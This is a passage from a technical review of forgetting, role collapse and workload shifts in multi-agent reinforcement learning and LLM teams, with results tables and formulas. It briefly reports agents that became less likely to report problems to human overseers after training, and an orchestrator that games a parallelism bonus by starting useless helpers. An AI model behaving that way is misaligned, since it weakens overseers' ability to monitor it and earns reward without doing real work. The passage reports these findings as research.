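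They compared plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to protect old skills, with several methods that do. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight θ_j was to an earlier task and adds a penalty for moving it away from its old value θ_j*:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_j^{*})^2$$

F_j is the estimated importance and λ sets the overall strength. Standard EWC adds a new penalty for every task, while Online EWC keeps a single penalty in which older tasks gradually count for less. A-GEM stores experience from earlier tasks and removes any part of the new gradient that conflicts with the gradient on that experience. PackNet reserves some of the network's weights for each task and then freezes them.

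| Method | Level 1 score | Level 1 forgetting | Level 3 score | Level 3 forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| EWC | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| A-GEM | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 |

Plain fine-tuning destroyed almost everything the cooks had learned. Their average score over 20 kitchens was 0.05, the same as a team would get by scoring 1 in the last kitchen and zero in the others. The training runs were long and could change every weight, so a short update with a step limit would probably do less damage.

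A team can forget little and still perform poorly. Teams trained with EWC and Online EWC both forgot very little in level 1 kitchens, but the EWC team ended with a much lower score because it learned later kitchens less well. The A-GEM team forgot far more than the EWC team but still ended with a slightly higher score at both levels.

Adding cooks sometimes made forgetting much worse. With Online EWC in medium-sized (level 2) kitchens, the forgetting score was 0.06 for two cooks, 0.10 for three and 0.82 for four. But forgetting fell between one cook and two, from 0.13 to 0.06 in level 2 kitchens and from 0.18 to 0.03 in level 1, so the results don't fully support Tomilin and colleagues' conclusion that continual learning gets harder with every agent added. In a simple navigation game, forgetting stayed at about 0.05 as the team grew from three agents to eight. Tomilin and colleagues suggest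 that the larger teams had less to forget because they had never learned the task well.

Some of the difficulty comes from learning new roles rather than forgetting old ones. In one variant, the researchers randomly made one cook the chef, who could not pick up plates, and the other the waiter, who could not pick up onions. The roles could switch in the next kitchen. With EWC, these restrictions lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.68, but forgetting rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. The teams learned new kitchens more slowly, partly because a chef's skills were little use to a waiter. The chef's longer job also delayed many of the soups.

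Tomilin and colleagues repeatedly saw three failures in recordings of the trained cooks. In single-pot fixation, both cooks wait at one pot while a finished soup sits in another. In deadlock, one cook blocks the square that the other needs and neither gives way. In role collapse, one cook earns enough reward alone that the other sits idle and has little pressure to learn. They didn't count how often these failures occurred or compare the recordings with earlier ones of the same teams. The failures can't be attributed to later training, because the cooks may never have learned to cooperate in those kitchens.

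### Whether cooperation fades before the score does

A team's score can stay the same while its division of work changes. To look for this, Tomilin and colleagues measured how differently the cooks act, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

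With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The paper's heterogeneity index is the average divergence between the action distributions of each pair of cooks, averaged over kitchens. The paper puts this index into the forgetting formula in place of the soup score and calls the result coordination forgetting. A value of 0.58 means the difference between the cooks shrank by about 58%.

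In the table below, each cell lists coordination forgetting first and ordinary forgetting second. MAS is similar to EWC but measures a weight's importance by how strongly it affects the policy's output.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.58 / 0.01 | 0.33 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.09 |
| Online EWC | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.14 |
| MAS | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.14 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
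| Plain fine-tuning | 0.00 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.95 |

With EWC, the score in level 1 kitchens hardly changed, but the cooks' actions became much more alike. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that cooperative structure can erode while the score stays steady. They think this happens because the number of soups rarely depends on which cook does what. A penalty that protects the score therefore lets the roles change, and EWC pulls the policy towards a compromise between all the earlier kitchens.

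The row for plain fine-tuning casts doubt on this interpretation. Tomilin and colleagues say that performance and coordination collapsed together, but coordination forgetting was zero, which means the heterogeneity index didn't fall. Plain fine-tuning had the highest index of any method they plotted. The index measures how differently the cooks act rather than how well they cooperate, so it can be high even when they deliver almost no soup.

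The index can also miss changes in roles. The divergence is symmetric, so the index doesn't change if two cooks swap jobs completely. A cook who only fills pots and one who only serves soup both spend their time moving and interacting, so their actions may look similar even though their roles are distinct. Counts of who loads, plates and delivers each soup would be easier to interpret.

The exact figures should also be treated with caution, because the results differ between analyses and the coordination figures have no error margins. Ordinary forgetting in level 1 kitchens is 0.30 with MAS in this analysis but 0.03 in the main comparison, and with plain fine-tuning it is 0.95 here and 0.70 there. The evidence shows that a team's behaviour can change considerably without affecting its score, but it doesn't show that the team became worse at cooperating.

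### Learning to work with a new partner

Tomilin and colleagues ran a more targeted experiment in which they trained one cook and kept its partners unchanged. The cook learned to work with eight partners in turn, training for 100 million steps with each. Three of the partners had learned strategies incompatible with each other's. The other five followed simple rules: one imitated a person, one handled only onions, one handled only plates, one acted at random and one stood still.

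The cook learned to work with each partner under all the training methods. With plain fine-tuning, its score with a partner collapsed almost as soon as training with the next one began. With Online EWC and the online version of MAS, it often kept a score near or above 1 with its earliest partners long after it had moved on to others. Since the partners and the kitchen stayed the same, the losses can only come from changes in the learning cook, which could still make soup but no longer in a way that suited its old partner.

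Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, found similar losses in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players try to build ordered stacks of cards in each colour. Players see everyone's hand except their own and can give only a limited number of hints, so successful pairs develop conventions about what a hint or a discard means. Agents that play very well with copies of themselves often fail when paired with other agents because their conventions differ.

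Nekoei and colleagues took an agent that already played well with a copy of itself and trained it with five fixed partners, one after another. They rescaled scores to run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the game's maximum of 25 points. They measured forgetting as the agent's best score with an earlier partner minus its final score with that partner, averaged over the earlier partners. They also retested the agent after a few training steps with each partner. Adam and SGD are optimisers, which turn gradients into weight changes. Experience replay adds stored games played with earlier partners to the new training.

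| Training method | Final score | Forgetting | Score after brief retraining | Forgetting after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, Adam | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Online EWC, Adam | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Experience replay, Adam | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Plain fine-tuning, SGD | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Experience replay, SGD | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
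| All partners together, Adam | 0.70 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| All partners together, SGD | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

With plain fine-tuning and Adam, the agent's score with a typical earlier partner fell by 0.60 on this scale, or 15 of 25 points. Brief retraining recovered about a quarter of the loss, so some of the old skill was easy to recover even though the agent had stopped using it.

Switching from Adam to SGD reduced forgetting from 0.60 to 0.15, a larger reduction than any protective method achieved with Adam. But SGD also learned less from each partner. Even when it trained with all the partners together, so that there was no earlier partner to forget, it reached only 0.50, compared with 0.70 for Adam. Part of the reduction in forgetting therefore comes from SGD having learned less in the first place.

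Training with new partners also brought benefits. After training with experience replay, the agent's average score with 20 agents it had never played with rose by 8.1 points to 16.3, while its score with a copy of itself fell by 3.0 points to 20.9. A second agent, which had also learned to predict its own hidden cards, gained 1.3 points with unfamiliar agents and lost 1.5 with a copy of itself. Whether this training is worthwhile depends on who the agent will play with.

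The self-play result shows that training damaged one of the agent's original abilities as a side effect. It doesn't test an old team with one new member, because both players are copies of the updated agent. A version-swap test would also pair the updated agent with its original version, to show whether the new habits had broken the old conventions. Nekoei and colleagues kept the partners fixed throughout and say that current methods have extreme difficulty coping with partners that also learn.

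### When a few games are not enough

In practice, an agent may have only a few games to adapt to a new partner, rather than millions of steps. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tried to fine-tune an Overcooked cook over 50 episodes with each of nine unfamiliar partners. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change.

| Learning rate | All weights, average score | Final layer only, average score |
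|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| 0.0000001 | 29.9 | 29.6 |
| 0.000001 | 28.3 | 29.1 |
| 0.00001 | 22.1 | not reported |

The lowest rate hardly changes the cook, so its starting score was probably about 29. The best setting improved on this by only half a point. At the highest rate in the table, the cook scored worse with all nine partners than at the lowest rate, and the researchers report that even higher rates consistently made training unstable. In a wider comparison across five kitchens, fine-tuning raised the average score from 56.2 to 56.3.

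The update could therefore damage cooperation before it taught the cook anything useful about its partner. Wang and colleagues did not retest the cook with earlier partners, so their results don't measure forgetting. But they do show that a low learning rate is not enough by itself, since it can prevent damage just by keeping the cook's behavior from changing.

These results fit with those from longer training. Tomilin and colleagues' cook trained for 100 million steps with each partner, which was enough to learn a new way of working and overwrite the old one. Wang and colleagues' cook had fifty episodes, too little experience to learn from, and larger updates only made its behaviour worse. A short fine-tuning run can therefore do harm even when it brings no improvement.

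### What it costs to keep old skills

Methods that protect old weights tend to slow down new learning. In level 1 kitchens, Tomilin and colleagues compared each method's learning with that of a team trained from scratch in the same kitchen. Their transfer score, which is negative when earlier training slows learning, was −0.58 for EWC, −0.21 for Online EWC and −0.05 for PackNet. A-GEM's score was slightly positive at 0.04, but it allowed much more forgetting. Plain fine-tuning scored −0.32, so teams trained without any protection also learned more slowly than teams trained from scratch.

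The cost of protection can grow with the number of updates. After 10 kitchens, EWC and Online EWC had similar scores, at 1.60 and 1.55. After 100 kitchens, EWC had fallen to 0.23 while Online EWC still had 1.45. Standard EWC had added a new penalty for each kitchen until the network could hardly change. Online EWC instead multiplies the old importance values by 0.9 at each new task:

$$F^{(k)}_{\text{online}}=0.9\,F^{(k-1)}_{\text{online}}+F_k$$

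After 20 tasks, the importance values from the first task keep only about 14% of their original weight. This keeps the network flexible, but protection for the oldest skills gradually fades. A developer who tests a protective method on only two or three updates could easily miss both effects.

Many of these results also depend on labelling the current task for the policy. Tomilin and colleagues gave each kitchen its own output layer, or head, on top of a shared network. Without separate heads, performance fell to about a third for all three protective methods they tested. When training moved to new partners, separate heads helped Online EWC and Online MAS but not plain fine-tuning, which overwrote the shared network. A team that meets tasks in an unpredictable order would have to identify each one before it could choose the right head.

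Training on old and new partners together gave the best Hanabi scores, but it requires access to all of them at once. Experience replay needs only stored games, and Nekoei and colleagues got better results when they stored more of them. In a product, joint training may be impossible because the old teammates no longer exist, and replay may be impossible because the developers have deleted the logs.

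Freezing part of a policy protects some of what agents have learned while letting the rest adapt. Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that have to move into formations. A graph describes each formation, with agents as nodes and their relationships as links. A graph neural network learns rules for combining information from linked agents, and training on a new formation can overwrite the rules that suited an old one. Their method, FROG, freezes the part of the network that reads the graph and trains only the part that chooses actions. The trained part can still forget, so they combine FROG with methods such as EWC, and they report that the combination substantially improves performance.

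Other methods add capacity for each task. Tomilin and colleagues describe three of them: MACPro adds output heads as new tasks arrive, RPG uses a second network to generate a separate policy for each task, and COMAD builds a library of coordination skills from recorded data.

Wang and colleagues adapt their model to new partners without changing its weights. The model, CooT, is a transformer that reads the last five episodes with its current partner and predicts the action that would suit that partner best. It learned this from games with 36 different partners. It averaged 68.8 across five kitchens, compared with 56.3 for the fine-tuned cook, although it did no better in one compact kitchen. When the researchers suddenly swapped its partner for one with a different style, it took between one and six episodes to reach its usual score with the new partner.

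Because CooT's weights stay fixed, learning about a new partner can't overwrite what it has learned about working with others. But new games replace its records of games with an old partner, so it has to work out that partner's style again if they meet later. Keeping more history helped only up to a point in one kitchen, where the score rose from 33.9 with one episode to 41.1 with five, then fell to 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to outdated information about the partner. CooT also needs to train with varied partners before deployment. With 12 training partners instead of 36, its score in the same kitchen was 24% lower.

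## How a shared reward lets roles collapse and work pile up on one agent

A teammate can keep all its skills and still stop contributing. A shared reward pays for the team's result, and after a targeted update the improved agent may be able to get that result almost alone. In a hypothetical team, agents A and B both attempt every task, and the team succeeds if either of them does. A succeeds with probability p and B with probability q, independently of each other. B's work matters only when A fails, so it raises the team's chance of success by

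$$(1-p)\,q$$

Suppose q is 0.8. When p is 0.5, B raises the team's chance of success by 0.40, to 0.90. Developers then train A until p is 0.95. B now adds only 0.04, although it is as good at the task as before. If the reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for each attempt by B, perhaps for computing time, an attempt used to raise the team's average reward by 0.30 and now lowers it by 0.06. Training the team further on this reward will teach B to do nothing.

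That saving is sensible if A is equally good at all the team's tasks, but it harms performance on the others if the update improved A on only some of them. Suppose A now succeeds 95% of the time on 90% of tasks, but still only half the time on the other 10%, and B can't tell the two kinds apart. B's work then adds 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.076 on average, which is less than it costs, so B learns to idle on every task. The team's success on the neglected 10% of tasks falls from 90% to 50%, but the total score doesn't reveal this loss because overall success rises from 90% to 90.5%.

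Here the whole team bears the penalty for B's effort, whereas in free-riding an agent bears the penalty for its own effort while others share the benefit. If B alone bore a penalty of 0.06, idling would leave B 0.02 better off but the pair 0.02 worse off, because A would lose 0.04.

B can also gradually become idle when effort carries no penalty. Reinforcement learning estimates from noisy results whether B's actions helped. Detecting a difference of 0.04 after the update takes about 17 times as many runs as detecting the earlier difference of 0.40.

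The argument fails when one agent can't finish the task alone. If the team succeeds only when both agents do, B contributes pq, and training A raises that contribution from 0.40 to 0.76. The argument also assumes that B is still learning, since a frozen B keeps working no matter how little it adds. The damage therefore appears only if developers train the team again after the targeted update or train all the agents together.

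### When one cook does the whole job

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, found this pattern in Overcooked. They trained language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to choose from a menu of short tasks, such as picking up an onion, which ordinary software then carried out. Each cook had its own low-rank adapter, and both received the team's reward. In a layout where one cook can run the kitchen alone, one did all the work while its partner idled, and the team still scored well. In a layout that forces the cooks to pass ingredients to each other, the same training method produced cooperation.

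The cooks had separate adapters, so shared weights can't explain why one partner was idle. But the models had earned no reward before training, so the cooks had no earlier division of work to lose. The same limit applies to the role collapse Tomilin and colleagues saw in their recordings of trained cooks.

Fewer active agents may also mean harmless specialisation. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) distinguishes this from free-riding by measuring total work in a game where five language-model agents clear waste over repeated trials. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemma 4 31B kept their total cleaning high and their returns steady or rising, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned noticeably less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding.

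Even without training, agents can do less when a partner is generous. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models contributed to a common pool that had to reach a target. Most gave less as Grok 4.20, a generous contributor, filled more of the other seats. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped once the pool had reached the target, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start. In both of these games, agents have separate interests, so free-riding appears more readily than it would in a fully cooperative team.

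### A reasoning agent that stops reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a team that solves mathematics problems in turns. A meta-thinking agent sets intermediate goals and monitors progress, while a reasoning agent carries out the calculations. Both use the same weights with different instructions. A training method called ReMA gives every turn the same credit, which depends only on the final answer.

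After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks, or copied or summarised what the meta-thinking agent had written. To measure how much a step mattered, the researchers blocked the model's attention to that step in every layer and compared its predictions for the next step with and without the block. They defined the step's causal influence as the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. A blank has little influence because the next step would have been much the same without it. Influence doesn't measure usefulness, though, since a misleading step can also strongly affect the next one.

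In the untrained team, both agents had substantial influence. As ReMA trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.0% without training and 74.4% with it. Adding instructions that discouraged trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence and raised accuracy to 75.6%. These differences are three and six problems out of 500, so they could easily be due to chance.

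On average across seven mathematics benchmarks, the team trained with ReMA scored slightly higher than the untrained team but lower than a single agent that had received ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues propose Dr. MAMR as a remedy.

| Model size | Untrained team (%) | Trained single agent (%) | Team trained with ReMA (%) | Team trained with Dr. MAMR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50.24 | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
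| 14B | 55.41 | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

They trace part of the laziness to ReMA's loss, which averages over the turns in each attempt, so each turn of a two-turn attempt gets three times the weight of a turn in a six-turn attempt. When both attempts succeed, training reinforces the short one more strongly, and early in training the attempts with lazy steps tended to be short. The averaging therefore acts like the penalty on effort in the example with A and B, although nobody intended to penalize turns. They argue that the bias also favours short attempts when both fail, but their formula implies the opposite, because each turn of the short attempt then gets three times the penalty.

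Dr. MAMR removes this averaging and adds two rewards. The first is for causal influence, averaged over similar steps from different attempts so that it depends less on wording. The second is for useful restarts, in which the reasoning agent discards its earlier work and begins again. A restart earns this reward if it makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

With the 7B model, Dr. MAMR scored 52.3% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 42.6% for ReMA. Its score fell to 47.9% with averaging over turns, to 45.3% without the influence reward, and to 50.6% without the restart reward. Both measures against laziness therefore seem to help, though part of the gain comes from restarts. The two roles also share weights, so conflicting gradients could have weakened the reasoning agent too.

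### Roles that never develop

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reports that roles failed to form in a team whose weights never changed. The planner, executor and critic all used the same 7-billion-parameter model. An automatic search rewrote their instructions one role at a time and kept a rewrite only if the team did at least as well as before on validation tasks. The executor's instructions grew to about 420 characters of practical advice, such as opening a closed container before taking something out of it. The planner's and critic's instructions stayed empty.

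The team completed 76.9% of 134 simulated household tasks, and an executor working alone with its own improved instructions completed 75.4%. That difference is two tasks and could be chance (p = 0.80), and the team made 1.8 times as many model calls. In a shopping simulation, the team scored 0.185 and the lone executor 0.245, though this difference could also be chance.

Dylan and colleagues conclude that a small frozen model has no room for a second distinct role. But the search gave the extra roles little opportunity. Its budget of model calls was fixed and a team uses more calls per step, so it tried only three rewrites for the team, compared with eight for the single agent. In a comparison more generous to the team, both got the same number of practice runs and tied at 73.9%.

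The critic also helped when the executor was weak. When the search improved only the critic's instructions, the critic and an unimproved executor succeeded 75.4% of the time, about 10 points more than the 65.7% that executor achieved alone. The planner and critic together added 1.5 points to an improved executor. (1 − p)q predicts this pattern because a better executor leaves less for its teammates to fix. However, the figures are too imprecise to confirm it. A second search over the executor's instructions alone reached only 73.1%, which is below the first search's result by more than 1.5 points.

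The planner and critic began with empty instructions, so the search took nothing away from them. But a prompt edit can remove existing roles. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) deleted the role descriptions from teams solving mathematics problems. For all three models tested, the share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer rose from at most 12.0% to at least 84.6%. The new instructions also asked every agent for its current best answer, which probably caused part of the increase. Distinct roles had not improved the teams' first answers.

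### Helpers created to earn a bonus

Some developers reward an orchestrator for sharing out work, but this can lead to pseudo-parallelism, where the orchestrator starts helpers that do nothing useful because running agents in parallel earns reward. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (Moonshot, 2026) calls this spurious parallelism and describes a training method meant to prevent it.

The method trains only the orchestrator and keeps the helpers frozen, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which helper went wrong. Left to itself, an orchestrator may settle into doing the whole job alone, which the report calls serial collapse. Training therefore adds two bonuses to the reward for the task itself:

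$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting helpers, the second for helpers that finish their assignments, and the third for the quality of the final result. The first term alone would encourage the orchestrator to start as many helpers as possible. The second discourages this, but the orchestrator could still earn it by giving helpers trivial assignments. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ therefore fall to zero during training, so that only the task reward remains.

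The method also limits the number of critical steps, which approximates how long the team takes:

$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_t\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

The number of critical steps at each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of its slowest helper. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step dividing 30 steps of work among three helpers. An even split takes 11 critical steps, but the total rises to 29 if one helper gets 28 steps and the others get one each. Adding ten helpers with nothing useful to do would not shorten the even split. Limiting critical steps therefore discourages both load imbalance and useless helpers.

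According to Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot has not published its schedule for reducing the bonuses, or enough detail for others to reproduce the training. This makes it hard to tell how much each safeguard contributes. Running more helpers also doesn't guarantee a faster team. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash gained the most speed from parallel work with a moderate number. Kimi's helpers may still have done useful work, since uneven assignments would also limit the speedup.

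### Routers that favour one model

Work can also pile up on one model when a router generally favors it. A router is a small model that assigns each query to one of several language models. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested routers on RouterBench, which includes 11 models. As the permitted cost per query rose, several routers sent almost every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. If every result were known in advance, a router that chose the cheapest of equally good models would use GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

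One analysis split each router's scores into each model's average over all queries and a remainder specific to each query. When two models were equally good, a regression-based router preferred the more expensive one 97.6% of the time. This rose to 98.6% when the router used only the averages and fell to about half the time when it used only the query-specific part. The router had learned that some models are better in general and applied this even to queries where they had no advantage.

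An earlier version of the paper called the problem routing collapse. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that this version attributed the problem to small prediction errors, which can change the choice between nearly equal models. The later experiments show that random errors alone make choices unstable but favour neither model.

The proposed solution, EquiRouter, ranks the models for each query and learns to prefer the cheaper of two equally good ones. On RouterBench it matched the strongest model's accuracy at 89.1% of that model's cost, while the best competing router needed 97.5%. Removing the preference for cheaper models raised EquiRouter's cost only to 89.3%, so most of the saving came from other parts of the design.

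Routers can also send too many queries to the weakest model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the correct choice for 79.3% of queries, but the trained router sent it almost all of them. The router sent 621 queries to this model that were too hard for it, and only one query to a larger model than necessary.

Overusing a strong model mostly wastes money, while overusing a weak one produces wrong answers. In both studies, each query goes to a single model, so the models never have to cooperate. They also compare routers rather than tracking how fine-tuning one model changes the load.

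### How training changes the division of work

The most direct measurements of changing workloads come from a team that didn't collapse. For Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, a 120-billion-parameter model played both a chief executive and up to eight specialists that the executive could hire. Every agent received the same credit for the team's result, as in ReMA, but the division of work became more elaborate during training:

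| Measure | Early in training (%) | Late in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hires with a leading role, in software-building tasks | about 1 | 11 |
| Runs that include a review by another agent | 40 | 67 |
| Opening plans that divide the building work by component | 71 | 36 |
| Opening plans with separate building, testing and review | 22 | 49 |

One likely reason is that the team had a deadline, so a second worker could raise the reward even when the first was competent. This made many tasks more like the case where one agent can't do everything.

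The training made the agents less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios, though they still refused harmful actions almost without exception. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because the reward never gave credit for it, but they did not isolate the cause. If they are right, a shared reward can weaken a useful behaviour even while the agents divide their work well.

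*Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports another case in which roles did not collapse. Two agents trained together on a path-planning task reached 96.0% accuracy, which fell to 6.0% when they swapped policies, because joint training had made their roles so distinct that neither could do the other's job. Training them separately and then combining them gave only 16.0%.

None of these experiments shows how updating one agent in an established team shifts workloads, and there is little direct evidence on this. Mixture-of-experts models offer a partial analogy. Each of their layers contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) found that fine-tuning left a stable pattern of expert use characteristic of the training data. Fine-tuning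 the attention layers changed this pattern more than fine-tuning only the experts did. This makes sense because attention layers help determine the router's input, so changing them can redirect work even if the router stays the same.

Other experiments changed the data rather than one component. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) switched models to a new kind of data halfway through training. Without load balancing, some experts were overloaded before and after the switch, which mostly changed which ones. Imbalance also rose briefly after the switch under the most effective balancing method, because that method had adapted most closely to the old data. In *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026), changing only the image resolution changed load imbalance more than fivefold. Image and text tokens tended to go to different experts, and these differences had roughly cancelled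 out in the training mix.

*A Replicate-and-Quantize Strategy for Plug-and-Play Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to spread the load more evenly among its experts tended to lower its accuracy. The analogy with a team is limited because experts are parts of one network and don't choose whether to make an effort. These studies therefore provide evidence about shifting loads but not about free-riding.

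### Paying agents for their own contributions

Credit assignment means deciding how much of the team's result to reward each agent for. Whether this keeps B working depends on the rule. A marginal-contribution rule rewards B for the difference between the team's result with B and without it. The Shapley value averages B's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. After the update, B adds 0.80 if it joins first and 0.04 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.42.

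| Payment rule | B's expected gain from working, before A's update | After A's update |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Shapley value | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| B's own success | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If B incurs a penalty of 0.1 for working, only the last two rules keep it working after the update. The marginal-contribution rule gives B the same average incentive as a shared reward, but a somewhat clearer learning signal, because B is no longer rewarded for successes that A would have achieved alone. The last two rules preserve B's role by rewarding it more than its work currently adds, which may be worthwhile if the team still needs B for tasks where A hasn't improved.

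Experiments mostly support using credit assignment to help teams learn. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), nine agents learned faster with marginal-contribution credit than with a shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. However, the agents did not interact, and the method did not beat a simple rule that gave the whole reward to the winning agent. The method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also compares results with and without each agent. It often improved pairs of agents on mathematics problems, but the gains varied with the model and the dataset.

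*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines Shapley-based credit with rewards for the final result and for valid intermediate steps, and reports improving on other multi-agent methods by an average of 14.05%. In *COSAC* (2026), four small language models answered ten science questions in turn. When the reward required them to agree on the correct answer, individual credit raised their final reward from 0.838 to 0.910. When the reward depended on each agent's own correctness, shared credit had the higher average, though the error bars overlapped.

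These papers mainly report gains in learning speed and team performance. In Mao and Perrault's kitchens, a team can score well while one agent idles, so a developer who adopts one of these methods still has to check that every agent is doing its share.

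## How this compares with forgetting and the alignment tax in single models

A single model can also lose abilities when developers train it on a narrow goal. Researchers have studied this for longer than damage in teams, and with better controls. They often train a model on one task and then test it on many others, which team experiments rarely include. However, these experiments have no teammates, so they can't show what happens to an agent when its partner changes.

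Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new. It happens because the old and new skills use some of the same weights. The gradient calculation for a planner and a worker that share weights also applies to two skills in one model, such as biology and mathematics.

The usual measure of the damage is the average loss over K tasks that were not part of the training:

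$$F=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(c_k^{\text{before}}-c_k^{\text{after}}\big)$$

Here c_k is the model's score on task k. Because F is a total score, a gain on one task can mask a loss on another. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) instead bases its definition of forgetting on how consistently a model behaves from one update to the next. This is closer to what matters to a teammate, which may depend on a behavior that no benchmark measures.

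### Drift away from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model will forget. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

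Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on old tasks hardly changed. Models trained by imitation reached the same level on the new task only by losing old skills, and the loss was sharpest when the new task was mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model π₀ to the fine-tuned model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task τ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

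A developer can measure this without any of the old tasks. To compare it with other predictors, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to retrain many times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so many different policies could earn a perfect score.

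The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

| Quantity | R² in the small network |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between distributions | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

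In the language models, the best predictor had a lower R² of 0.71. Weight changes were weak predictors, which suggests that a developer can't judge the risk of an update from how far the weights moved.

Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it learns from the model's own outputs. Suppose that, given a picture of a 4, the original network outputs "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with probability 0.2 and "7" with probability 0.2. Rewarding every even answer can remove the "7" and keep the ratio between the other two, which raises "4" to 0.75 and "2" to 0.25. The KL divergence from the new policy to the old one is 0.22. Imitating examples that label every even digit "2" would be just as accurate, but the divergence would be 1.61.

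Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning finds the policy closest to the original among those that always earn the reward. Their proof measures closeness by the KL divergence from the new policy to the old, while their best predictor of forgetting uses the opposite direction. They also trained the small network to imitate labels chosen to minimise the divergence, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Closeness to the original therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

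This may partly explain why AgentFlow's planner got worse when trained to imitate GPT-4o and better when trained with reinforcement learning. Training on GPT-4o's plans could have shifted the planner's outputs far from its original ones. Li and colleagues did not measure this shift, so this is a guess.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation, but they found a weaker link with KL divergence. Across two small models, three training tasks and three methods, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Some of their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model show why:

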